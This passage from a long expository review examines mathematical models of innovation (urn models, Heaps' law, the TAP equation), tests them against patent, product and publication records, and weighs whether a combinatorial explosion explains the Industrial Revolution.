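|---|---|---|---|
| Words in books | 280 million words | 0.45 | 37% |
| Artists on Last.fm | 19 million plays | 0.56 | 47% |
| Songs on Last.fm | 19 million plays | 0.68 | 60% |
| Edited pages on Wikipedia | all edits to March 2012 | 0.77 | 71% |
| Tags on Delicious | 140 million tags | 0.78 | 72% |

The urn can match any of these exponents with the right ratio of ν to ρ, so a match is a weak test. The relation between the two laws is a better test because it leaves nothing to adjust. It holds for rare words in the whole book collection, where α is about 2.25 and 1/β is about 2.2. In *Moby-Dick*, however, α is 1.22, which implies a β of 0.82, but the measured β is 0.60. Tria and colleagues explain that a single book is too short to show the rare words properly.

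The exponents also depend on what one counts. Homer's *Odyssey* has an exponent of 0.70 in Greek but 0.50 in two English translations, because Greek words take more forms and each form is counted as a separate word. Individual Wikipedia editors differ from the site as a whole because they keep moving to new pages at a roughly constant rate. One made 14,613 edits to 8,619 different pages. The urn model produces this pattern when ν is larger than ρ.

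### Do novelties cluster in time?

If one novelty leads to another, related novelties should come close together. To check this, Tria and colleagues gave related items a common label. Songs shared a label if they were by the same artist, and Wikipedia pages shared one if the same older page was the first to link to them. To count only novelties, they kept only each person's first play of a song or first edit of a page.

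They measured clustering with entropy. For an artist who appears four times in a record, they divided the record from the artist's first appearance onwards into four equal parts and counted the appearances in each. If the counts are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the shares p are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the entropy, −Σ p · log p, divided by its maximum of log 4, is 3/4. An even spread would give 1, and four appearances in the same part would give 0.

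The real records had lower entropy than shuffled copies and more short gaps between related items, so related novelties do cluster. In the records of three listeners, entropy dipped at around ten appearances, which is about the number of songs on an album. But clustering does not necessarily mean that one novelty made the next possible. Someone who plays a new album from start to finish produces a cluster of ten novelties, although all ten songs were already available.

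The evidence from books and tags is weaker still. Tria and colleagues had no good way to group words by topic, so they gave each word its own label. Their result shows that people tend to reuse a word soon after using it, but not that one new word leads to others.

The simple urn gives no extra weight to related colours, so it cannot produce these clusters. In a second version, balls related to the last draw keep their full weight, while all others have a lower weight, η (eta). This version reproduces some of the main features of the clustering, but the exponent β no longer has to equal ν/ρ. In one simulation with ν = 10, ρ = 8 and η = 0.3, the exponent was only about 0.375, whereas growth in the simple urn would be linear for the same ν and ρ. The exponent of a real record therefore does not show how strongly novelties trigger one another.

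### Walks through a network of ideas

Iacopini, Milojević and Latora (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Innovation Processes*, replace the urn with a network in which points are ideas and links join related ideas. A walker moves at random from point to point, and each time it crosses a link, it strengthens that link and becomes more likely to use it again. A novelty is a first visit to a point. The adjacent possible is the set of unvisited points linked to visited ones. The network itself never grows.

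Even so, the walk follows Heaps' law as long as many points remain unvisited. On networks with 100,000 points and a few long-range shortcuts, Iacopini and colleagues obtained exponents throughout the range from 0 to 1 by changing how much each crossing strengthens a link. Related novelties also clustered in time without any extra rule.

Iacopini and colleagues then extracted concepts from twenty years of abstracts in four sciences and linked concepts that shared an abstract. The number of distinct concepts grew with exponents from 0.82 in astronomy to 0.91 in economics. The walk reproduced all four exponents, but only after they tuned the amount of strengthening for each field, from 6 in economics to 330 in astronomy. The networks also contained all twenty years of concepts from the start, so the model cannot explain where new concepts come from.

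### New combinations of familiar things

Tria and colleagues concede that their urn leaves recombination in a "black box". Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, account for some of it by counting new pairs and triples of neighbouring items. In "to be or not to be", the fifth word is a repeat, but the pair "not to" is new. The number of distinct pairs grows with its own Heaps exponent, which cannot be lower than the exponent for single items because every new item also creates a new pair.

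They measured these exponents in the records of 807 Last.fm listeners, 19,622 books and 18,909 sequences of words from scientific titles. Listeners who found new songs at the same pace often differed widely in how fast they formed new pairs, so the exponent for single items leaves out much of how people explore. Scientific titles had higher exponents than books, perhaps because they pack specialised terms together and avoid repetition.

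To reproduce these results, Di Bona and colleagues let a walker enlarge its network in two ways. A first visit to a point adds new points, and a first crossing of a link opens links between points the walker has already visited. The model fits the exponents for both items and pairs. But a pair here is only two consecutive items, such as two songs in a row on a playlist. Unlike an invention made from two parts, it does not become a new item that can be combined further.

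Other systems do not follow Heaps' law, and in some the number of distinct items grows only as the logarithm of the number of events. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Time-Dependent Urn Models reproduce the full spectrum of novelties discovery*, cover such cases by letting the urn's parameters change over time. For example, if ν/ρ shrinks as 1/ln t, the growth equation becomes dD/dt ≈ D/(t · ln t), and D grows as ln t. The drawback is that an urn whose parameters can change freely can fit almost any curve that gains at most one item per draw.

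### Other mechanisms that produce the same laws

In *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible*, Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018) tried to rule out rival explanations with a third regularity, Taylor's law. It describes how much the number of distinct items varies between records of the same length. In real texts, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to the mean. The urn reproduces this when ν is smaller than ρ, because a run that finds many colours early stays ahead of the others. Independent draws from a single fixed list of word frequencies do not, because their standard deviation grows only as the square root of the mean. Tria, Loreto and Servedio conclude that no model with a fixed space of possibilities can produce all three laws.

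Their own paper contains a counterexample. If a colour gets only ρ − (ν + 1) extra copies on its first draw, every draw adds exactly ρ balls, and the urn becomes a Poisson–Dirichlet process. This process follows all three laws and is also exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a sequence is statistically identical to independent draws from a fixed, infinite list of frequencies chosen at random before the first draw. Each run has its own list, much as each book has its own topic, which accounts for the extra variation between runs.

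The three laws therefore cannot show that one novelty opens the way to another. Evidence for that has to come from the order of events. The clustering test uses this order, but the walk on a fixed network also passes the test.

Heaps' law can arise even when each novelty makes the next one less likely. Holehouse, Redner and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model of function growth explains hidden self-similarities across biological and social systems*, model the kinds of protein in microbes, the functions of US federal agencies and the occupations in cities. In one version of their model, the chance of a new kind is inversely proportional to D, the number of existing kinds, so dD/dN = p₀/D, where N is the size of the system and p₀ is a constant. D then grows as the square root of N. An urn in which ν is half of ρ follows the same law, although each novelty in the urn makes the next one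 more likely. If existing kinds grow in proportion to their size, the two models also share a Zipf exponent of 2.

Taylor's law could distinguish the urn model from the model of Holehouse and colleagues, because a run with unusually many kinds slows down in their model but stays ahead in the urn model. Their model also allows a narrower range of Heaps exponents, none above one half, so it could not fit the tags on Delicious.

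### At most one novelty per event

A single draw can reveal at most one new colour, however strong the triggering, so D can never exceed t and β can never exceed 1. In the TAP equation each combination gets its own chance, but in an urn all the possibilities compete for a single draw. If each novelty added a million new colours, almost every draw would be new, but D would still grow by at most one per draw. The same limit applies to the pairs that Di Bona and colleagues count, because each event forms only one pair with the event before it.

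These models measure time in events, however, and events can become more frequent. If the number of events doubles every ten years, the number of distinct items also doubles every ten years when a constant share of events is new. It doubles every twenty years when it grows as the square root of the number of events, and rises by the same amount each decade when it grows as the logarithm. Bellina and colleagues report a pattern like the logarithmic one for US patents, whose number has grown exponentially since 1900, while the number of distinct technology codes rose linearly until 1980.

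An explosion in calendar time would require the pace of events to explode, and the urn models take that pace as given. One could add feedback by assuming that the number of events per year is proportional to D^a. Since D grows as t^β, where t is the number of events so far, the pace is then proportional to t^(aβ), and the number of events becomes infinite at a finite date if aβ is greater than 1. When a constant share of events is new, any a above 1 is enough. When D grows as the square root of the number of events, a must exceed 2. Fits to Heaps' law provide no estimate of a because they use only the order of events, not their dates.

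## Do patent and product records show invention by combination?

Patent offices label inventions by the kinds of technology they involve, and several groups have used these labels to count combinations in real inventions. Other researchers have used reports of new products and keywords from biomedical articles. These records show that most inventions combine existing technologies, but they give little evidence of the explosive growth that the TAP equation predicts.

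### How a patent becomes a combination

In the US system, a technology code consists of a broad class and a narrower subclass. Code 505/160, for example, stands for using superconductors above 30 kelvin (−243 °C) to measure or test something. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) count 474 classes and about 161,000 codes in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*. Every patent has one main code for its most important claim and may have any number of others. Researchers treat each distinct set of codes as a combination.

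Youn and colleagues illustrate the counting with five patents.

| Patent | Codes | New codes | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes |
| 2 | A, B | B | yes |
| 3 | A, B | none | no |
| 4 | C, D, E | C, D, E | yes |
| 5 | E | none | yes |

Patent 5 counts as new because no earlier patent had code E on its own. The example therefore contains five patents, five codes and four combinations. Since a single code also counts as a combination, the number of combinations does not by itself show how often inventors combine technologies.

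### How many inventions combine technologies?

Youn and colleagues applied this method to US patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 per cent had at least two codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by the end of the period.

Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially. Almost every early patent introduced a new code, partly because inventors were rushing to patent technologies that already existed. New codes then became much rarer, while new combinations kept pace with patents. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents had a new combination, and the rest reused an old one.

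In *Inventing Modern Invention*, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024) found a less steady pattern. They digitised the US patent office's yearbooks, covering about 1.6 million patents, and used other databases to extend the record to 2000. The share of patents with new combinations, whether of full codes or of broad classes, fell in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then rose rapidly between 1920 and 1950. New combinations of classes usually mark a larger departure from existing technology. The share of patents with these fell again from the 1950s, while the share with new combinations of full codes kept rising until at least the 1980s.

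The constant 60 per cent comes from a straight line that Youn and colleagues fitted to running totals. More than half of all US patents date from after 1980, so recent decades dominate the line and can hide large swings in earlier ones. The yearly shares are better evidence of whether the rate has been constant, and they suggest that it has not.

The middle of the twentieth century also stands out on another measure. Youn and colleagues calculated the share of multi-code patents whose codes all came from one class. That share was about half before 1930, fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, and has since returned to about half.

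Hartog and colleagues connect the rise after 1920 with the spread of industrial research laboratories. Using surveys of these laboratories, they identified 2,504 patent owners that had one. Laboratories produced a disproportionate share of the patents with new combinations of classes, especially when teams filed them. Hartog and colleagues argue that laboratories made it easier for specialists in different fields to work together. This effect is hard to separate from the choice of field, because new combinations rose fastest in communications, electronics and chemistry, though they also rose in the study's other three broad fields. If Hartog and colleagues are right, changing how research is organised can raise the rate of new combinations, whereas the TAP equation keeps its success rates fixed.

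### How much of the space have people explored?

The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs. The patent office had granted roughly 8 million patents by 2010. At 60 new combinations per 100 patents, that makes about 5 million combinations, or fewer than one for every 2,500 possible pairs, even before counting larger groups. Many of the unused combinations are useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues imagine, so these figures don't show how many good inventions remain.

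Youn and colleagues found that the gap between possible and realised combinations of patent codes has widened. However, they counted possible combinations using the average number of codes per patent, which has grown. The result could be different for combinations of a fixed size.

In biomedical research, the share of possible topic combinations that articles have covered falls sharply as the combinations get larger. *Evolution of biomedical innovation quantified via billions of distinct article-level MeSH keyword combinations* (Petersen, 2022) analysed 27,875 subject terms in about 25 million articles. Specialists at the US National Library of Medicine assign these terms and mark those that describe an article's main topics. By 2018, about 4 per cent of the 388 million possible pairs of terms had appeared together as main topics of an article, but only about six in every billion possible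 groups of four had.

The share of possible pairs in use was rising, while the share of possible groups of four in use was falling. By 2018, each new term increased the number of possible pairs by about 0.007 per cent. In Petersen's fit, the number of pairs in use grew by 0.016 per cent with each new term, about twice as fast.

Inventors do not choose combinations at random. When there were 10,000 codes, they had used about 10,000 of roughly a million possible combinations of average size, so a random choice would have repeated an earlier combination about 1 per cent of the time. Youn and colleagues square this figure and get 0.01 per cent, but both figures are far below the 40 per cent of patents that reuse a combination.

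They also found that inventors use a few codes very often and most codes rarely, as in the urn models. But unlike the first colours in the simple urn, older codes have hardly any advantage over newer ones.

### Does a larger stock of technologies speed up invention?

The explosion in the TAP equation depends on new items leading to further invention. In the patent record, technology codes serve as the parts, and their number rose only linearly until 1980. Bellina and colleagues report that the number of patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially afterwards.

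They reproduce this with a version of the TAP equation that uses the number of codes, K, in place of time. If P is the number of patents, then

dP/dK = Σ αⁱ · C(K, i) ≈ e^(βK), where β = ln(1 + α).

The number of patents therefore grows exponentially with the number of codes. If codes increase by the same number each year, patents also grow exponentially over time. The best-fit β is about 0.0000418. At the 2020 total of 160,586 codes, this means about 821 more patents for each new code.

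This version cannot blow up at any finite number of codes. Its formula counts combinations as the TAP equation does, but new patents do not add to the stock of codes, so there is no feedback. A good fit would suggest that patents come from combining technologies, but not that an explosion is coming.

The fit also underestimates the share of patents with a single code. In the sum above, these account for only about 7 of the 821, or less than 1 per cent, whereas Youn and colleagues found about 12 per cent.

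The two studies also disagree about when the codes appeared. Youn and colleagues write that about 150,000 had accumulated by the late nineteenth century, but Bellina and colleagues' straight line from 1800 to 1980 would put half of the new codes after 1890. Both groups used the same classification, and Bellina and colleagues do not discuss the difference. The difference matters because, in their formula, an increase from 150,000 to 161,000 codes would raise the number of patents by only about 60 per cent, while the actual number has grown more than tenfold since 1900. If Youn and colleagues are right about the codes, most of the growth in patents must have another source, such as more inventors and firms.

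Biomedical articles also show that new combinations can keep appearing with few new parts. Petersen found that 99 per cent of new combinations contained only existing terms, and that new combinations did not reliably surge in years with many new terms. The number of new combinations rose roughly in proportion to the number of articles, though at a lower rate after the early 2000s. Between 2005 and 2018, each article added an average of 0.7 new pairs of main topics.

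The method partly guarantees this result. An article with four main topics can add at most six new pairs, and a patent can add only one new combination. So neither count can explode unless the number of documents does. The same limit applies to the urn models.

Exponential growth in patents is evidence against a model in which every pair of patents has a fixed chance of producing another. It is compatible with models in which old inventions go out of use, and with the two-scale TAP equation before its takeoff.

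### Innovation in Swedish organisations

Product records offer a more direct test of the feedback loop because they show what each organisation did earlier. Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, collected 3,086 innovations that 1,493 Swedish organisations brought to market between 1908 and 2016. The data come from edited articles in two engineering trade journals, not from advertisements or press releases, and include 54 of the 71 major engineering innovations on an independent list. They also avoid a weakness of patents, many of which never lead to a product.

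Taalbi begins with an organisation that has made k innovations and can search all combinations of its product types. If each combination has λ parts, its rate of innovation is proportional to

k^(1 + h(λ − 1)),

where h is the exponent in Heaps' law for the number of its product types. Taalbi's estimate of h is 0.59, so combining pairs would give an exponent of 1.59 and a blow-up. But organisations have limited money and staff. If these limits hold back the search, the rate is proportional to k itself, and growth is exponential.

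The records mostly fit the second case. In the main regression, the exponent was 0.997, so an organisation with twice as many past innovations introduced about twice as many new ones per year. When organisations had few past innovations, the exponent was about 1.5, close to what the first case predicts for pairs, but this faster growth did not last.

The evidence for an exponent of exactly one is weaker than this estimate suggests. When Taalbi averaged the observations by the number of past innovations, the exponent was 0.65 without controls and between 0.86 and 1.02 with them. The regressions also leave out organisation size, and large firms would tend to have many innovations in both the past and the present even if no innovation led to another.

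Taalbi adds that these results concern single organisations. Innovation in the whole economy could still grow faster than exponentially if the number of innovating firms rose quickly enough, but Taalbi expects limits on growth to make such periods temporary.

### Can past products predict the next ones?

The Swedish records are also relevant to Kauffman's claim that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. Taalbi built a "product space", a network that links two product types when organisations with experience in one tend to innovate in the other.

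Suppose firm A made 80 per cent of all car innovations in a decade, and half of its innovations up to then were electric motors. Firm B made the other 20 per cent and had no experience with motors. The link from motors to cars then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.4. Taalbi measures how close an organisation is to a product type by averaging the strength of these links over all the organisation's past innovations.

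Organisations were more likely to innovate in product types close to their earlier ones. This pattern was clear when they returned to a type they had made before, but less consistent when they moved into a new one. The number of new product types within reach also varied by industry. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, it was higher for steel and radio producers than for shipbuilders and paper makers.

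Taalbi concludes that the adjacent possible is partly predictable. This is reasonable for broad product groups, which already existed in the classification. It does not contradict Kauffman's claim about the uses of a screwdriver, because someone who knows that a motor maker may move into cars still does not know which car it will build or what people will do with it.

### Citations, labels and working parts

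Technology codes show which technologies an invention combines but not which earlier inventions it builds on. Koppl and colleagues looked for this descent in patent citations. Their later account of the TAP model, *Explaining Technology* (2023), treats the patents that cite a given patent as its descendants. In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, a critique of the theory, Diamond (2026) reports that the model closely fits these data and that the number of descendants rises over time as a power law. Bellina and colleagues describe the same work as modelling the distribution of descendants.

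Diamond doubts that the close fit proves much. Examiners at the US patent office add about 40 per cent of citations, and experienced examiners add fewer than new ones. Legal requirements and search technology also affect the number of citations. Koppl and colleagues got the fit only by excluding combinations of more than four parts, which Diamond considers arbitrary. A citation also doesn't necessarily mean that one invention contains another, since patents cite earlier work to show what people already knew. Descent data are therefore weak evidence for the feedback loop.

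Sources disagree about who chooses a patent's technology codes. Youn and colleagues write that patent examiners do, while Hartog and colleagues say that outside contractors do. In either case, inventors cannot make their work look more original by choosing unusual codes. The codes do reflect real differences in novelty. Patents that a separate text analysis identified as breakthroughs were 84 per cent more likely than others to have a new combination of classes, and 66 per cent more likely to have a new combination of full codes.

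But the office designed the codes to help people search for earlier inventions, and whenever it adds a code, it reclassifies all the old patents that fit. This keeps the definitions consistent over two centuries, but it can date a technology to decades before anyone recognised it as a separate kind. The newest technologies may also not have their own codes yet. Both effects make new codes look rarer in recent years, so they may explain part of the slowdown since 1870. Between 2013 and 2015, the office also moved most patents to a system it shares with the European Patent Office. The old list then largely stopped growing for administrative reasons, which makes the figure of 821 patents per new code in 2020 hard to interpret.

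Most importantly, patent codes are labels, not working parts. They cover only what is new in a patent, and each patent must cover a single invention. Youn and colleagues point out that inventors can patent the components of a jet engine but not the whole engine. Patent records therefore miss one of the clearest examples of combination, the assembly of thousands of parts into one machine.

This matters for another prediction of the TAP model, that goods will have more and more component parts. Diamond reports that Koppl and colleagues lacked the data for a systematic test. The number of codes per patent has risen, but it can rise while the number of parts falls, so the increase does not show that goods have more parts. Electric cars, for example, have fewer moving parts than petrol cars, regardless of the codes on their patents. Keywords don't measure working parts either, since a biomedical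 article can add a new pair of terms by testing a drug against a disease, even if it reports that the drug does not work.

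## Can a combinatorial explosion explain the Industrial Revolution?

For thousands of years, most people lived close to subsistence. Around 1800, income per person began to rise and kept rising, first in Europe and North America and then in most of the world. Scholars have proposed many special causes, including the exploitation of workers, Calvinism, England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, inheritance by the eldest son and a growing respect for commerce. Koppl and colleagues argue that none of these was necessary for the Industrial Revolution. In their account, people have tinkered with the goods around them in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and the takeoff came once there were enough goods to combine.

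### Tinkering without a special cause

In the TAP equation, the number of goods plateaus and then takes off. Koppl and colleagues add two steps to link this to incomes. First, people adopt a new good only if it is worth more than anything else they could have made with the same labour and materials, so every new good that lasts raises output. Second, while new goods are rare, the population grows and absorbs the gains, and income per person stays low, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. Once new goods arrive fast enough, population growth cannot keep up and incomes rise.

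Koppl and colleagues call this a deflationary explanation. They say the takeoff could have come at another time or place, and that England was first largely by accident. In the short book *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) extend the model and test it on 2,000 years of world GDP and on US patents. They describe the explosion as slow to arrive but inevitable.

### From the number of goods to world output

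The model of 2018 feeds the item count into a production function, the formula economists use to relate output to what goes into making it:

Y = M · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3).

Y is world output, K is capital (machines, buildings and tools), and L is labour, which equals the population in this model. M is the number of kinds of goods. It replaces the usual technology term, so doubling M doubles the output from the same labour and capital. In each step, people save a quarter of output as new capital, and a fixed share of existing capital wears out.

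A combination of i goods succeeds in one step with probability P / (θ · i)^ρ. A larger P raises the success rate for combinations of every size, a larger θ lowers it, and ρ sets how quickly it falls as combinations get larger.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Kinds of goods in AD 1 | 50 or 88 |
| P | about 0.0006 |
| θ | 6 |
| ρ | 2 |
| Largest combination | 4 goods |
| Share of output saved | 25% |
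| Capital lost per step | 6% or none |
| Population in AD 1 | 170 million |

With these values, a given pair has about four chances in a million of yielding a new good in one step, and a given group of four has about one in a million.

Koppl and colleagues report a reasonable fit to world GDP from AD 1 to 2015, but their model takes population from historical estimates and does not explain it. If capital grows in step with output, the production function simplifies to Y ∝ M^1.5 · L. World population rose from 170 million to more than 7 billion over the period, so this input alone multiplies output more than fortyfold. Much of the bend in the GDP curve therefore comes from the population estimates rather than the item count.

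Growth in M has to account for the rest. Koppl and colleagues put world income per person in 2008 at 11 to 17 times its pre-industrial level. Since income per person grows as M^1.5, the number of goods has to rise only five- to sevenfold, giving the modern world between 250 and 600 kinds of goods. Yet the estimates by Steel and colleagues in the first section imply a millionfold increase in tools since ancient Mesopotamia, which would make people a billion times richer under this formula. In the GDP fit, M is really a productivity index on a convenient scale, but the combinatorial part of the model requires an actual count of goods.

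### How much the fit proves

ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), an essay by one of the book's co-authors, reports that the model matched world GDP almost perfectly after Devereaux adjusted the parameters. The essay also acknowledges that nobody can know how many technologies existed at a given time in the past, so it is hard to judge how well the model's item count fits.

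Diamond, an economist, regards the exercise as curve fitting. He objects that a P of 0.0006 is supported only by the fit it produces, and that the limit of four parts is unrealistic. Even a pencil has at least five: wood, paint, graphite, a brass ring and an eraser. The pencil is a weak example, because a tinkerer in the model can join some of the parts first and add the others later. But Diamond is right to suspect the limit, because it creates the plateau at these parameter values. In the version by Steel and colleagues, each extra part makes success a hundred times less likely, so larger combinations hardly matter during the plateau. In the model Diamond criticises, the success rates fall so slowly that groups of four already produce 85 per cent of the new goods when 50 goods exist. Allowing groups of five would make growth six times faster from the start, and with no limit the first step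 would add about 30 million goods.

The starting number of goods is no better grounded. With 50 goods, the production function implies a capital stock of about nine times the output of one step. Losing 6 per cent of that would exceed what people save, so capital would shrink. Koppl and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and either starting with 88 goods or setting the loss to zero does so. Neither 50 nor 88 comes from a count of Roman goods. Because groups of four dominate, the time to takeoff is roughly proportional to 1/(P · M³). Starting from 3,000 goods instead of 50 would give the same date only if P were about 200,000 times smaller.

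The published values also leave the timing unclear. Adding up the expected waits between new goods gives about 62 steps to blow-up from 50 goods and about 11 from 88. For the model to reach 2015 without blowing up, a step would have to be at least 33 years in the first case and about 180 in the second. Koppl and colleagues give no step length in the 2018 paper and list one value of P for both starting points. If a step is a year, as a 6 per cent loss of capital would suggest, P can be no more than about 0.00002 for 50 goods and 0.000003 for 88. They may have refitted P for each curve. If they didn't, the listed values cannot reproduce all the curves.

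According to Diamond, the book presents the good fit as strong evidence because the assumptions are so simple. The evidence would be stronger if the parameters had been set using data other than GDP. Because P can be chosen freely, the model can put the takeoff in any century, so only the shape of the curve tests it.

The patent citations from the previous section could provide a separate check. The distribution of descendants per patent follows a power law with a slope of 1.30, and ProSocial World gives a range of 1.10 to 1.35 for simulated goods. Because the simulated slope depends on the parameters, this match is only modest support. A convincing test would check whether the parameter values that fit GDP also produce a slope of 1.30.

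### More kinds of goods or more knowledge?

Diamond also questions replacing knowledge, the variable economists use, with the number of goods. After Henry Ford adopted the assembly line, his factories made far more cars, but nearly all were the same black Model T. A smartphone replaced Diamond's separate phone, music player and camera, so better knowledge left him with fewer kinds of things. When Steve Jobs returned to Apple, he cut its long list of computers to four, and the company recovered. The TAP equation also counts a slightly better mop and a reusable rocket as one new good each.

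A defender could answer that variety grew among machines instead of among the things people bought. Much of the early Industrial Revolution consisted of making familiar goods such as cotton yarn and iron more cheaply, which took new spinning machines and furnaces. This answer fits the cotton mill better than the assembly line, whose main novelty was the arrangement of the work. Even if variety and output rose together, the production function requires output to double whenever the number of goods does, and Koppl and colleagues don't measure whether it did.

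### Why England, and why then?

Diamond's most serious complaint is that the model cannot explain why the takeoff began in England. Around the year 1000, China had more advanced technology and a much larger population. In the model, a region with 10 per cent more goods than another should take off in about three quarters of the time the other takes, if the two are isolated and have the same success rates. China's lead would therefore make it the likelier place for the takeoff to begin.

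Koppl and colleagues can appeal to chance to explain England's lead. In the random version of the model, starting from 50 goods, the standard deviation of the time to takeoff is about 16 per cent of its average, or roughly 300 years in a wait of 2,000. An accident of that size could put England ahead. But with 3,000 goods, the standard deviation falls to about 2 per cent, or 40 years, because chance averages out over a larger stock. The appeal to chance therefore depends on an implausibly small starting count. Andrecut's spatial model allows innovation to flare up in one region and die out in another, but it doesn't explain why England would be the region that took off.

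Koppl and colleagues bring institutions into the argument through what they call grabbing, in which some people seize what others have made. They retell a story from the Roman writer Petronius about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor made sure that nobody else knew the secret, then had him killed for fear that gold would lose its value. They also cite officials in medieval China who could expropriate property in the emperor's name. They argue that grabbing lowers P, but that even a very low P eventually leads to takeoff.

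That answer leaves a larger role for institutions than it seems to. Halving P doubles the wait, so a society due to take off after 2,000 years would need 4,000. If institutions can change P by a factor of two, they decide whether the Industrial Revolution comes in the age of steam or about 2,000 years later, which is most of what historians want to know. Diamond adds that bad enough institutions could reduce P to zero, preventing takeoff altogether. He also quotes a passage in which the book accepts that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China, and treats favourable institutions as a first approximation that can be dropped when convenient. The deflationary argument is reasonable as a claim that takeoff was likely sooner or later, but it does not show that law and culture had little effect on the date.

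Diamond's other comparisons vary in strength as evidence. North and South Korea had the same language, history and technology in 1945, yet only the South grew rich. This shows how much institutions matter to growth, but South Korea caught up largely by adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere, and the TAP equation is about goods that are new to the world. Britain's lead over France in the eighteenth century is more relevant. France had more people and science at least as good, but several French inventions, including gas lighting and the screw propeller, were developed mainly abroad.

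He would also restore inventors and entrepreneurs to the explanation. John Fitch ran a steamboat on the Delaware for a summer but, without strong patent protection, could not raise the money to continue. Robert Fulton later succeeded. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed smooth transport for his wares, so he campaigned for a canal and became the project's treasurer. These examples show that new goods depend on people's efforts, but they leave open whether somebody else would have made the same things a few years later. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, which suggests that somebody else often would have.

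### Other models with the same curve

A long plateau followed by a takeoff does not require combinations. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the idea that each person has some small chance of thinking of something useful, which everyone else can then use. If A is the level of technology and L the population, then

dA/dt = g · L · A,

where g measures how inventive people are. In a Malthusian world, better technology feeds more people instead of making each of them richer, so L rises along with A. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population itself, which is the simple hyperbolic growth of the first section. Kremer found that world population did grow faster as it got larger, from prehistory until the 1960s.

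Kremer's model and the TAP equation have different feedback loops. In Kremer's model, new ideas allow the population to grow, and a larger population produces more ideas. In the TAP equation, existing goods combine to form new ones, and the number of people trying things out is not a variable. Neither account needs Calvinism or the Glorious Revolution to explain the Industrial Revolution, and Kremer's is no better at explaining why China was not first.

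Unified growth theory also explains why population growth eventually slowed. In the model that Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000, a larger population speeds up technological progress, and faster progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. The economy moves on its own from a Malthusian phase, through a period in which population and income both grow, to modern growth with small families. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that their own model does not explain this last change. They criticise models of this kind for leaving the mechanism of invention vague and for assuming deliberate investment in knowledge when early people merely tinkered. The criticism is fair, but a more explicit mechanism is an improvement only if its parameters correspond to something measurable.

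In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones asked the same question as Koppl and colleagues. His model combines Kremer's loop with institutions that reward inventors, and it reproduces the history of population and income. In his simulations, the most important factor in the transition was a rise in the share of output going to inventors. Koppl and colleagues object that Jones's model needs many parameters. Their own model has nine and takes population as given.

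Other accounts put institutions or culture first. The economic historian Douglass North stressed secure property rights in England, and Deirdre McCloskey stressed the new dignity of merchants and inventors. Justin Yifu Lin argued that civil service exams drew China's most ambitious people away from invention. These accounts try to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England, which the deflationary models largely leave to chance, but it is easy to find something special about England in hindsight. Institutional or cultural changes can also produce the same GDP curve as a combinatorial explosion. Steel and colleagues admit that an ordinary model without explosive feedback would match the GDP data if outside causes had raised the rate of innovation within a century or two.

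### Observations that could tell them apart

All these models can produce an upturn around 1800, so the GDP curve doesn't show which is right. Regions that lost contact with one another provide better evidence. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and from each other at the end of the last ice age. If only the stock of goods mattered, regions that started with similar tools should have progressed at similar rates, apart from chance. If the number of people mattered, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and Kremer pointed out that they did. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in that order. But with so few regions, differences other than size could explain the ranking, such as Eurasia's supply of animals and plants suitable for farming.

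Islands give a larger sample. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Better tools may also have fed more people, so the link could run both ways, but an equation with no population term gives no reason to expect a link at all. Diamond mentions the Tasmanians, who lost the ability to build boats after the sea cut them off, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Ridley blames their small population, which supports Kremer better than it supports Diamond's emphasis on entrepreneurs. Koppl and colleagues could fix their model by letting P rise with population, but it would then include Kremer's cause as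 well as their own.

A sudden fall in population would distinguish the TAP equation from Kremer's model more clearly. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans around 1350 and left most of their tools and techniques intact. The TAP equation predicts no change in the pace of invention, while Kremer's model predicts a slowdown. Labour also became expensive, which may have encouraged labour-saving inventions, so a test would need a good record of inventions by type from before and after the plague.

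The combinatorial account also predicts how the number of goods grows. When groups of four dominate, the number takes seven eighths of the time before blow-up to double. If the count rises about sixfold between AD 1 and 2015, it should have doubled by around 1770 and tripled again by 2015, and it should reach infinity within two decades after that. Historians could check the earlier part of this curve without using GDP, because customs lists and household inventories record what kinds of goods people traded and owned.

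*A reconstruction of the time series of global technology*, by Paradiso, updates a record of inventions that Samuel Lilley published in 1948 and derives a series for the world's level of technology from about 5000 BC to the present. The series moves much like world GDP per person, which supports the link between technology and income that all these models assume. It does not show whether combinations, population or institutions drove the technology. To separate these causes, researchers would need similar series for individual regions to compare with each region's population and laws.

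## What became of the dates at which growth was to become infinite?

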